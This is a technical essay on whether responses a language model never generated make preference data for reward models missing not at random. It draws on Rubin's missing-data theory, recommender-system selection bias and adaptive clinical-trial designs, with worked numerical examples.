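# Unsampled language model responses as missing-not-at-random data for reward models

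## Preference data, reward models and the three kinds of missing data

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how much people would like that response. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of people choosing between two or more responses to the same prompt, and then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

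The responses that people compare come from a language model. If the model never produced a particular response, no rater saw it, and the data contain no judgment of it. Statisticians have studied missing data for half a century, and they care more about why values are missing than about how many are. A viewer may leave a film unrated because they expected to dislike it and never watched it, so the missing rating is a clue to what the rating would have been. Statisticians call such a value "missing not at random". It is not obvious whether the label also fits responses that a language model never gave, and the answer depends on how the preference data were produced.

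### One record, from prompt to label

Given the prompt "Why does bread dough need to rest?", a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Software draws two responses according to those probabilities. Response A is two plain sentences about gluten relaxing, and response B is four paragraphs of chemistry. A rater reads both and picks A, which adds one record to the dataset containing the prompt, the two responses and the pick.

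*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect preference data. A language model already trained on example answers generates pairs of responses, and human labelers state which response in each pair they prefer. This model is the generating policy, meaning the policy whose responses reach the labelers.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset from NVIDIA, each task consisted of one prompt and two responses. Three to five annotators judged each task independently, and each had to prefer one response. The label was the rounded mean of the three annotations that agreed most closely.

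Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, developed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36. Most of the responses came from models trained on example answers, and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The generating policy was therefore a mix, which is common.

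Preference labels are relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is often better than the alternatives shown without being correct in any absolute sense. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### From labels to scores

To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

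P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of response A to that prompt. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. That is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

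loss = − average over judged pairs of log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

If the reward model scores the rater's chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31 to the average. If it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the pair contributes 1.31, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss.

The average includes only judged pairs. A reward model still gives a score to any text, because it is a neural network, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For a response that no rater saw, that score is an extrapolation from the responses that raters did see.

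The loss also determines scores only up to a constant per prompt, so a score of 2.3 means nothing on its own. Adding 5 to the scores of both bread-dough responses leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the predicted odds and the loss stay the same too. Because raters compare responses to one prompt at a time, the added constant can be 5 for this prompt and −20 for the next. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions predict exactly the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift all scores before reinforcement learning so that the answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

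In the last stage, the policy generates responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No human judges these responses. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a reference policy, usually the one from which training started. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty stops the policy from straying too far from the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

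Even with the penalty, the policy still produces responses that no rater has compared. The reward model has to score them using only what it learned from the judged pairs.

### The table of possible judgements

A complete set of preference data, which nobody has, would be a table with one row for every possible prompt and pair of responses. The first columns would hold the texts, and the last would record which response a rater would pick if shown the pair. Because raters disagree, each entry would be one rater's answer on one occasion, not a fixed fact about the pair.

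Nearly all of the last column is blank. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and so roughly 10^940 pairs of such responses for a single prompt. The InstructGPT data filled at most 1.2 million rows, the number of pairs from 33,000 prompts if each had nine ranked responses.

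The blanks have different causes. Some rows are blank by chance. If the policy gives a response a probability of 1%, that response appears in only about 8% of sets of eight sampled responses. Collecting the data again might fill the row.

Other rows hold a response whose probability is above zero but so small that it will never come up in practice. The policy might put a probability of 10^−40 on answering the bread question in Latin verse. After a trillion draws, the chance of having seen one such answer would still be around 10^−28, so no realistic labelling budget would fill that row.

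Nearly every exact wording of a long response is extremely improbable, including the wordings that raters saw. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−30. The distinction between responses that were not sampled this time and responses that will never be sampled is therefore more useful for kinds of response than for exact strings. For example, a short, plain explanation of gluten will come up repeatedly, even though its wording changes each time.

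In the remaining rows, the blank is guaranteed because the sampling settings rule the response out. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses typical settings, sampling eight responses per prompt with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. It uses these responses to test finished reward models rather than to collect preferences, but the settings work the same way in both cases. Temperature rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A value below 1 makes likely tokens more likely but leaves every token some chance. Top-p then sets a cutoff. Before each token, the software ranks the candidates, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 95%, and discards the rest. A response that needs a discarded token at any point has a probability of exactly zero.

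A row needs both of its responses, so one that cannot appear is enough to keep the row blank for good.

### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

A judgement can be missing by chance or with certainty, and in either case its absence can be unrelated to what the rater would have said. The statistical theory of missing data is about whether the two are related. It starts with Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may leave the process that causes missing data out of the analysis. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), the popular practice was to assume that values went missing totally at random.

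The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the categories that grew out of Rubin's paper by describing a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the chance of a blank has nothing to do with the data. The scale's batteries run flat, and whatever happened to be next in line goes unweighed.
- Missing at random (MAR): the chance of a blank may depend on what the analyst has recorded, but not further on the missing value itself. The scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. Someone noted the surface each time, and among objects on the same surface the failures are pure chance.
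- Missing not at random (MNAR): the chance of a blank depends on the missing value even after the analyst has taken everything recorded into account. The scale fails more often when the object is heavy.

The phrase "at random" in MAR is misleading, because the missing values can follow a strong pattern. If a scale fails nine times in ten on carpet and never on tile, the missing weights are still MAR as long as the surface is recorded. Whether data are MAR therefore depends on which variables are recorded as well as on the scale. If heavy objects tend to stand on carpet and nobody records the surface, the same missing weights are MNAR.

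*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact condition for MAR. The data are MAR if the observed pattern of blanks was equally probable under any two complete versions of the data that differ only in the blank cells. MCAR is stricter and requires the pattern to be equally probable under any two complete versions, even if they also differ in the observed cells. MNAR tends to get no definition of its own, and *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) notes that two of the standard treatments appear to use it simply for "not MAR". The three terms came into use as a set after Rubin's paper, which never mentions MCAR and instead describes data as "observed at random".

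Seaman and colleagues also found that researchers had been using MAR in two senses, often without noticing. In Rubin's sense, the condition must hold only for the pattern of missing data that occurred. Most later writers use a stronger sense, in which it must hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The stronger sense is the relevant one for reward models because the question is about a way of collecting data, not a single dataset.

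### When the cause of the blanks can be ignored

Statisticians call a missing-data mechanism ignorable when an analysis that leaves it out reaches the same conclusions as one that models it. Rubin showed that this holds for likelihood-based and Bayesian methods if the data are MAR and the parameters that govern missingness are "distinct" from those that govern the data, meaning that the value of one set places no restriction on the other.

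The reasoning is short. Write f(y) for the probability of a complete table y under the analyst's model of the data, and g(m | y) for the probability of the pattern of blanks m given that table. The analyst does not know what the blanks hold, so the likelihood of what was observed adds up every way of filling them in:

likelihood = sum over all fillings of f(y) × g(m | y)

Under MAR, g(m | y) is the same for every filling, since the fillings differ only in the missing cells, so it factors out of the sum. The remaining sum involves only the model of the data, and g does not depend on that model's parameters. The parameter values that fit best with g in the formula therefore also fit best without it.

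Suppose 100 objects averaging 10 kg stand on tile and 100 averaging 20 kg stand on carpet. The scale reads every object on tile and a random half of those on carpet. The 150 readings average 13.3 kg, but the true average is 15 kg. An analyst who averages each surface separately and weights the two equally gets 15 kg, give or take sampling error, without modelling why the scale fails. If the scale instead fails on the heavier half of the carpet objects, the carpet readings are too low on average, and reweighting by surface can't correct this because the heavier carpet objects have no readings. Another page of the same textbook, *Ignorable or nonignorable?*, similarly describes the assumption as a belief that the available data are enough to correct for the missing data.

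Rubin's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. *Missing Data Assumptions* (Little, 2021) gives an example in which the analyst can safely ignore the mechanism although MAR fails. Seaman and colleagues warn against reading "ignorable" as a "broad licence" to forget that data are missing. Missing values still reduce the available information, and the result still depends on the analyst's model of the data being right. In most applications, nobody can test MAR, because doing so would require the missing values.

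The Bradley–Terry loss is a likelihood that includes the prompts, the responses and the raters' picks, but has no term for how each pair of responses was selected for rating. Standard reward model training therefore ignores the missing-data mechanism.

### Propensity, and the question in exact form

In Rubin's framework, every data point has some probability of being missing. The propensity of a response or pair of responses is one minus that probability, or the chance that it is selected for judgement. If software draws two responses independently from a policy that gives A a probability of 1% and B a probability of 2%, the propensity of the pair in that one draw is 2 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0004, where the factor of 2 accounts for either order. Rows that are blank by luck have propensities like this one. The propensity is negligible for the Latin verse and zero for a response that top-p has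 cut off. A propensity of zero is a problem for any kind of missing data, because the data will hold no direct evidence about that row however long collection goes on.

Unequal propensities do not make the blanks MNAR. The carpet and the tile had unequal propensities too. What matters is whether anything still connects the propensity to the judgement after the analyst has used the information on file. For a single row, let M = 1 if the row is blank, let J be the judgement it would have held, and let W stand for everything recorded, including the judgements in rows that raters did fill. The blank is missing at random if

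P(M = 1 | J, W) = P(M = 1 | W)

and missing not at random if the two sides differ. In words: does the chance that a row is blank depend on the judgement it would have held, once everything recorded is taken into account?

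## The argument from recommender systems

The standard example of judgements that are missing not at random comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products. Such a system learns from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, and users leave most of the cells blank. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) reports that blanks outnumber ratings by about a hundred to one in typical film data.

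A user's rating of a film is recorded only if the user watches the film and then chooses to rate it, and taste affects both steps. People watch what they expect to enjoy, and their expectations are often right, so the films they would have given two stars tend to stay unrated. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this selection bias in their survey of the field, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. They attribute it to users' freedom to choose what they rate and class the resulting data as MNAR. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, likewise describe missingness in recommender systems as "inherently preference-dependent".

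Users' preference for good films does not by itself make the blanks MNAR, because the analyst also has each user's other ratings. The blanks would be MAR if those ratings accounted for every choice of film, but they rarely do. Suppose two viewers have identical rating histories. One has seen the trailer for a new thriller, disliked it and stayed away. The other knows nothing about the film and happens to watch it. The first viewer would probably have given the film a low rating, and nothing in the table explains why only the second viewer rated it.

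### Chosen songs and random songs

High ratings dominate many rating datasets. On YouTube, about 90% of ratings took the maximum value, as Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) report in *Recommender Systems*. People may like most of what they come across and rate things whether or not they like them, or they may dislike most of it and rate mainly their favourites. Both explanations produce the same distribution of volunteered ratings, so to distinguish them, an analyst needs ratings of items that people did not choose themselves.

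The same group had already collected such data with LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service, for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007). Listeners rated songs from one to five stars, and the ratings influenced what their personal station played next. Over three weeks in August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study by clicking a link in the player. The main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the study's 1,000 songs.

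Each participant answered a survey and then rated ten songs, which the researchers had drawn at random from the 1,000. Each song came with a thirty-second clip. The researchers therefore had both the ratings that listeners had volunteered during normal use and ratings of randomly selected songs, from the same people and the same pool of songs.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs listeners chose themselves. Archimbaud and colleagues report that, for 2,361 of these listeners, ratings of self-chosen songs had two peaks, with one star the most common rating and five stars the second most common. The same listeners' ratings of random songs fell steadily from one star to five, with very few high ratings.

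Marlin and colleagues examined about 1,700 cases in which a participant had rated the same song both in the survey and when listening at home. The two ratings agreed well, which suggests that people were not simply harsher in the survey.

In the survey, 94% of respondents said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Asked directly, 65% said their preferences affect whether they rate a song. *Recommender Systems* attributes the lower figure for neutral songs to the design of LaunchCast. Rating was the only way to control what the station played, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they wanted more of or never wanted to hear again, and little reason to rate the rest.

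The researchers also used 400 participants to estimate the chance that a song gets a rating during normal use, given the stars the listener would award it:

| Stars the listener would give | Estimated chance that the rating exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was thus about sixteen times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. The chance of being recorded rises much more steeply with the rating than the survey answers suggest, and it is lower for hated songs than for neutral ones, unlike in the survey. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people hear, while the estimates cover both hearing and rating, and listeners who can steer their own station seldom hear songs they hate.

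### What ignoring the selection costs

Marlin and colleagues then trained a standard model, which groups listeners with similar tastes, on ratings of songs the listeners had chosen themselves, and tested it on ratings of songs picked at random. Without a correction for the selection, the model's lowest average error was 1.21 stars. When they built the chances in the table into the same kind of model, the error fell to 0.71.

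The improvement depended on having some ratings of randomly chosen items to estimate those chances from. When the model had to learn the chances during training, starting from those estimates, it still beat the standard version but did not come close to 0.71. The ratings people choose to give contain little information about how they would rate the other items.

The usual way of testing a recommender would have hidden the problem, because developers check its predictions against held-back ratings that users also volunteered. *Recommender Systems* gives an extreme case in which every rating on file is five stars. A model trained on them predicts five stars for everything and gets a perfect test score, even if every unrated item deserves one star. Marlin and Zemel (2009) found a similar problem with real song ratings in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*. Models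 with a term for how users select songs to rate were better than the standard model at predicting ratings of randomly chosen songs, but worse at predicting held-back ratings of songs users had chosen themselves.

Marlin and colleagues write that the gap between the two histograms is "not conclusive evidence" against MAR, because a richer model of listeners' tastes might account for it. The missing ratings would still be MAR, and the histograms could differ just as much, if a listener's recorded ratings fully explained which other songs they went on to rate. Their case against MAR rests on both the gap and the survey, in which most people said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

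*Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) compares ratings of chosen and random coats. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 290 workers each rated coats they had chosen from a stock of 300, plus 16 random ones. The two distributions of ratings again differed, though less than for songs.

Vernade and Cappé found that films with more ratings also have higher average ratings, in both MovieLens and Netflix data. A typical value from their estimates implies that a film with twice as many ratings as another would average about 0.17 stars more. This is weaker evidence, since good films may attract more viewers and the number of ratings is observed.

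*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for the selection of ratings by dividing the model's error on each observed rating by its propensity, the probability that the rating would be observed. A rating with a 1 in 50 chance of appearing therefore counts fifty times. The resulting average is unbiased as long as no propensity is zero. Developers know the propensities if their own system decides what people see, but must estimate them if users decide.

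### From songs to responses

It might seem that the comparison with language models breaks down at once, because raters usually judge the responses put in front of them, while listeners choose their songs. But Schnabel and colleagues do not limit the problem to choices made by users. One of their examples is an advertising system that mostly shows people the ads it predicts will interest them. They class the resulting data as MNAR too, on the ground that selection follows the very outcome the system is meant to improve. A language model trained on human preferences looks much like that advertising system. The argument runs as follows:

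1. Raters judge only responses that a language model generated.
2. Developers trained that model to generate responses that people like.
3. So a response that the model did not generate tends to be worse than the ones it did.
4. So the missing judgement of that response is missing not at random.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of standard practice, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes both in its outline of RLHF. Premise 2 is weaker in the first round of data collection, when the generating policy may have learned only from example answers, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. But people try to write good example answers, so even these models have learned to imitate responses that someone approved of.

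Premise 3 is true as a tendency, partly because of preference training. The more basic reason is that almost all of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses are gibberish, which even a model that had never seen a preference label would rarely produce. But the absence of a particular well-formed response is very weak evidence that it is low quality, because nearly every exact wording is absent. For example, if someone changed a few words in an explanation of gluten that raters liked, without changing its meaning, the new version would be just as good, but the model probably never generated it.

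The step to 4 is the disputed one. Under premise 3, absence is correlated with low quality, but for the data to be MNAR, that correlation must remain after the analyst accounts for everything recorded. The viewer who avoided the thriller had a reason that was not recorded in the table. What the corresponding hidden reason would be for a response is less clear, since the analyst has the prompt and can read the full text of any response in question.

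Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about the data used for alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, their paper for the data-mining conference KDD, surveys where methods for inferring cause and effect could help people who build language models. They treat the pair of responses as a treatment and the annotator's preference as its outcome, as in a medical trial. They point out that some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators, and that hidden confounding is a particular concern if responses or annotations are missing not at random (MNAR). Hidden confounding means that some unrecorded factor affects both which responses people see and how they judge them.

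They do not develop the mechanism much further. They cite one method for removing confounding during alignment and then propose a research agenda. The agenda includes explicit models of the missing data, sensitivity analysis (measuring how far a conclusion would shift if an assumption failed), and partial identification (giving a range of possible answers where the data can't support a single one).

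Frauen and colleagues give one concrete case, in a later passage on ranking finished models, where they suggest that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or lengthy examples. Those responses exist and annotators skip them, much as listeners skip songs. Frauen and colleagues do not explain how the absence of a response that no model generated could depend on the judgement it would have received, as step 4 requires.

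In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the recommender theory more fully to reward models, which they train on signs of approval such as a user copying an answer. Users decide whether to react, so this data is much closer to volunteered ratings than judgments from paid raters, who are assigned pairs to compare.

### Four responses to one prompt

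Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and raters approve or disapprove of one response at a time instead of comparing pairs. A response's approval rate is the share of raters who would approve of it if they saw it. The policy generates 1,000 responses, and a rater judges each one. The last two columns give the expected counts.

| Response | Approval rate | Probability of being sampled | Judgements | Approvals |
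|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.70 | 700 | 630 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 250 | 150 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 50 | 15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three premises all hold here. Raters judge only what the policy generates, the policy favours what they like, and the response it never generates is the worst of the four. The average approval of the sampled responses is

0.70 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.795

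while the plain average over all four responses is

(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.475

If the developers want to know how often people will approve of what this policy produces, 0.795 is the correct figure. The plain average corresponds to the usual goal in recommender research, which Chen and colleagues describe as predicting well across all pairs of users and items, not only those with ratings. As an estimate of that average, 0.795 is too high by 0.32.

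The gap looks like the LaunchCast result because well-liked responses fill the data, poor ones are scarce, and D, with a probability of zero, never appears. But such a gap does not show that the missing judgements are MNAR. It can also arise when values are MAR, as it did with the weighing scale that failed on a random half of the carpet objects. An average over observed values is biased whenever selection is correlated with the value, whether or not the records explain the correlation. To show that the judgements in the example are MNAR, one would have to find that the missing judgements of a given response, say C, differ systematically from the 50 on file.

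## Why the text of the response changes the classification

The missing judgements of C do not differ systematically from the 50 on file, because a rater's opinion of C cannot influence whether C is drawn. Software draws the responses using the prompt, the policy's weights and random numbers before the rater reads any of them.

### The draw comes before the judgement

Take one row of the table of possible judgements, with prompt x, responses A and B, and the judgement J that a rater would give. Software draws n pairs for this prompt from a fixed policy, and raters judge every pair. Write π(A | x) for the probability that the policy gives to A. In a single draw, the pair comes up with probability 2 × π(A | x) × π(B | x), and the row stays blank if it never comes up. So

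P(M = 1 | J, x, A, B) = (1 − 2 π(A | x) π(B | x))^n = P(M = 1 | x, A, B)

The middle expression contains the prompt, the two texts, the policy and the number of draws, but not J. The chance of a blank is therefore the same whether the rater would have picked A or B, so the blank is MAR even if the analyst cannot calculate that chance.

Developers trained the policy to produce what people like, so π(A | x) is related to J, but only across different responses. For example, the policy may give a clear explanation of gluten a hundred times the probability of a muddled one. For any one text, though, the probability is a single number, the same for raters who would like that text and raters who would not. The viewer who skipped the thriller had already reacted to the trailer, whereas the sampling of a response does not depend on any earlier reaction from the rater.

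*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the same condition in the language of causal inference. Like Frauen and colleagues, it treats what the rater sees as a treatment and the label as its outcome. Each person has a "potential outcome" for every pair they might see, and together these outcomes form that person's copy of the table of possible judgements. The paper's unconfoundedness assumption is that the label a person would give to any particular pair is independent of the pair they actually receive. A row is blank when the person received a different pair, so under unconfoundedness the blank gives no information about the missing label.

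They show that, under two more assumptions, the share of raters who prefer A among those who saw the pair equals the share among all raters, apart from sampling error. The assumptions are that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair, and that every pair has some chance of selection (positivity).

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unconfoundedness is "about who scores the texts and not their contents". In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. If users write their own prompts, the labels on jargon-heavy responses come mostly from people who like jargon. Assigning prompts to raters at random solves this, as does recording which raters are experts and analysing the groups separately.

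With a single fixed policy, the data meet a stricter condition than MAR, because selection depends only on the texts, which the table records in every row, and not on any judgement, missing or observed. Seaman and colleagues mention that some statisticians call this "covariate-dependent MCAR".

### Unbiased rates and a biased average

In the four-response example, 1,000 raters each judge one response, although each would have had an opinion of all four. About 630 of the 700 who see A approve of it, as do 150 of the 250 who see B and 15 of the 50 who see C. These rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 match the true approval rates. The estimate for C is less precise than the one for A, with a standard error of about 0.06 against 0.01, but it is not biased. The 950 raters who never saw C would have approved of it at the same rate of 0.3, because chance alone determined who saw it.

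If an analyst weights A, B and C equally, even though 70% of the judgements are of A, the average is 0.6, which is correct for those three. D has no estimate because it has no judgements, which is a failure of positivity rather than of MAR.

A simulation confirms that a biased average does not prove that data are MNAR. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 5,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, in which a variable was missing for half the people. A second variable, recorded for everyone, raised both the first variable and its chance of being observed. The average of the observed values was too high by 0.54. Using the second variable to fill in the missing values reduced the bias to 0.00.

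In this comparison, the fully recorded variable corresponds to the text of a response and the half-missing one to the judgement. Mathur and colleagues also estimated how steeply the half-missing variable rises with the recorded one, using only people with complete records and no correction. The bias was again 0.00. A reward model is similar to this regression, since it predicts the judgement from the text and does not estimate an average over all responses. However, the simulated regression had the right form, and nobody can guarantee that a reward model does.

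### What the analyst keeps

The derivation conditions on the full text of both responses. An analyst who keeps less than the full text may have to classify the missing data differently, as in the weighing scale example when nobody recorded the surface. Mathur and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining MAR relative to a set of variables S, written MAR(S).

Suppose A and C are both 50 words long, and an analyst keeps only the length of each response and the judgement. Each of the 1,000 raters has an opinion of both responses, which makes 1,200 approvals (900 of A and 300 of C) and 800 disapprovals. The file contains 645 of the approvals and 105 of the disapprovals.

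| What the analyst kept | Chance that an approval is on file | Chance that a disapproval is on file |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, response A | 70% | 70% |
| Full text, response C | 5% | 5% |
| Length only, A and C merged | 54% | 13% |

These data are MAR relative to the text and the judgement, but MNAR relative to the length and the judgement, because approvals are about four times as likely as disapprovals to be recorded. The raters and the policy behaved the same in both cases, but the analyst discarded the text, the only variable that explained the selection. The analyst would conclude that people approve of 50-word responses 86% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for A and C together and 44% among the missing judgements.

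Discarding a feature of the text does damage only if that feature affects both which responses the policy samples and how raters judge them. If a policy favours British spelling and raters do not care about spelling, an analyst can safely discard the spelling. Survey statisticians avoid the problem by including the variables that determined selection in the model. *Design of the Millennium Villages Project Sampling Plan* (2015) does this with household identifiers, among other variables, so that household selection is ignorable.

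Some reduction of the text is unavoidable, because nearly every exact wording appears at most once in the data and a reward model must generalize to new wordings. A safe reduction must satisfy what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call latent sufficiency, the assumption that a set of features captures everything about the prompt and the response that affects the reward. Length alone clearly doesn't capture all of this. They list factual correctness, instruction-following and style as possible features. They also want features of the prompt, since readers expect a summary to be more concise than creative writing.

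A neural reward model takes the whole text as input, so its training data remain MAR even if the trained network relies almost entirely on length. That reliance would be a fault in the model, and relabelling the data as MNAR would not fix it.

Keeping more variables can also add bias. When Mathur and colleagues repeated their simulation with an extra variable that shared one hidden cause with the half-missing values and another with their missingness, the bias returned, at −0.27. For the same reason, they argue that analysts of a Stockholm health survey should leave out income. They advise including fully recorded variables that affect either the values of interest or the chance that those values are missing, and the prompt and the text of the responses affect both.

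The label also depends on which of the two senses of MAR is meant. Seaman and colleagues call Rubin's sense "realised MAR" and the stronger one "everywhere MAR". They recount letters between the statisticians Heitjan and Diggle about a dataset in which values could have been missing but none were. Heitjan called the data MAR, but Diggle disagreed because the chance of observing a value depended on the value itself. Each was right under his own definition. The same disagreement could arise over preference data if raters were free to skip unpleasant pairs but skipped none.

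Plain sampling from a policy is everywhere MAR because the derivation holds whichever responses are sampled. Mathur and colleagues also use this sense of MAR, because claims about how an estimate behaves over repeated samples depend on it.

### When earlier judgements have shaped the policy

So far we have assumed a fixed policy. But developers often repeat the process over several rounds, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. They collect judgements, train the policy on them, and then collect judgements of the new policy's responses. From the second round on, the raters' earlier judgements affect which responses are sampled. This dependence does not necessarily make the data MNAR.

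Write θ for the raters' preferences, T1 and T2 for the texts drawn in rounds one and two, and J1 and J2 for the judgements of them. The events happen in this order:

1. The first policy draws T1, with probability P(T1).
2. Raters judge those texts, with probability P(J1 | T1, θ).
3. Developers train a second policy on T1 and J1, and it draws T2, with probability P(T2 | T1, J1).
4. Raters judge the new texts, with probability P(J2 | T2, θ).

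The probability of everything together is the product:

P(T1, J1, T2, J2 | θ) = P(T1) × P(J1 | T1, θ) × P(T2 | T1, J1) × P(J2 | T2, θ)

The preferences θ directly affect only the raters' judgments. They influence the second policy only through J1, so once J1 is given, they have no further effect on T2.

If the analyst still has the data from both rounds, P(T1) and P(T2 | T1, J1) do not depend on θ, so dropping them rescales the likelihood without moving its peak. The remaining factors form the likelihood that the analyst would have used if all the texts had been fixed in advance. For pairwise picks under the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the usual loss on the pooled data finds that peak. The adaptive sampling is therefore ignorable, and it stays ignorable with further rounds, which only add factors of the same two kinds.

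Statisticians have proved the same result for other adaptive designs. In *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, Chipeta and Diggle (2015) consider surveys in which researchers use earlier measurements to choose later sites. They factorise the probability in the same way and note that their argument closely follows Rubin's proof for MAR. In *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys*, Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues (2015) apply the result to malaria surveys around a wildlife reserve in Malawi, where earlier results help decide which households to visit next. They contrast this with preferential sampling, in which the choice of sites depends on the disease level itself and not only on measurements already taken.

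Clinical trials offer a closer match to preference training. Under the "randomized play the winner" rule, a ball drawn from an urn determines each patient's treatment. Each success adds balls for that treatment, and each failure adds balls for the other. Successful treatments become more common, much as approved responses do when developers train a policy on approvals. Lane (2019), in *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs*, notes that such a trial has the same likelihood, up to a constant, as one with no adaptation, but that "only the likelihoods are the same". In the adaptive trial, the number of patients on each treatment is random, and its distribution depends on how well the treatments work.

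As a result, simple approval rates pooled over several rounds are slightly biased, even when every judgement is recorded. Suppose half of all raters would approve of a response. One rater judges it, and the policy produces it again for a second rater only if the first approved. Half the time, the first rater disapproves and the recorded rate stays at 0. The other half of the time, the rate ends at 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. The expected rate is 0.375 instead of 0.5, because a response that the first rater disapproves of never gets a second judgement that could raise its rate.

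*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) gives the general formula, where N is the number of judgements and p̂ the observed rate:

bias = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N)

The bias shrinks as the expected number of judgements grows, so it matters little for a type of response with hundreds of labels and more for one with only three. The unbiased rates for A, B and C came from one fixed policy, under which N does not depend on the judgements and the covariance is zero.

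### When those judgements are lost

Now take T1 and J1 away. A developer is in this position if it samples responses from another company's model and hires its own raters to judge them. The other company trained the model on preference data that it never released. To write down the likelihood of what is left, the developer has to sum over everything the first round might have contained:

P(T2, J2 | θ) = P(J2 | T2, θ) × P(T2 | θ)

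P(T2 | θ) = sum over T1 and J1 of P(T1) × P(J1 | T1, θ) × P(T2 | T1, J1)

The sum combines the factor for judging with the factors for drawing, so θ no longer drops out. Which responses the model produces, and which it never does, is now evidence about what raters like.

Response D from the four-response example shows how strong that evidence might be. Suppose D's approval rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the developer considers both equally likely. The other company showed D to five raters and then trained its policy to stop producing D unless at least three of them approved. The developer knows this rule but has never seen the five judgements, and D never appears in the samples. A response with an approval rate of 0.2 fails the test 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 fails 6% of the time. If the developer takes D's absence into account, the probability that its approval rate is 0.2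 therefore rises from 50% to 94%.

Suppose instead that the company shares the judgements, and one of the five raters approved. The probability of the lower rate is then 98%, and D's absence adds no information, because the rule always removes D when only one of the five raters approves.

If the developer ignores the absence, P(J2 | T2, θ) is still the right likelihood for the new judgements, and the estimates for A, B and C are still unbiased. But estimates for responses outside the file can be wrong. A method that assumed D was about as good as the average of A, B and C would give it 0.6, when the true rate in the example is 0.1. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026), a review of spatial statistics, describes a similar error with pollution monitors. If most monitors are in heavily polluted places, an analysis that ignores how their locations were chosen may overstate pollution across the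 region.

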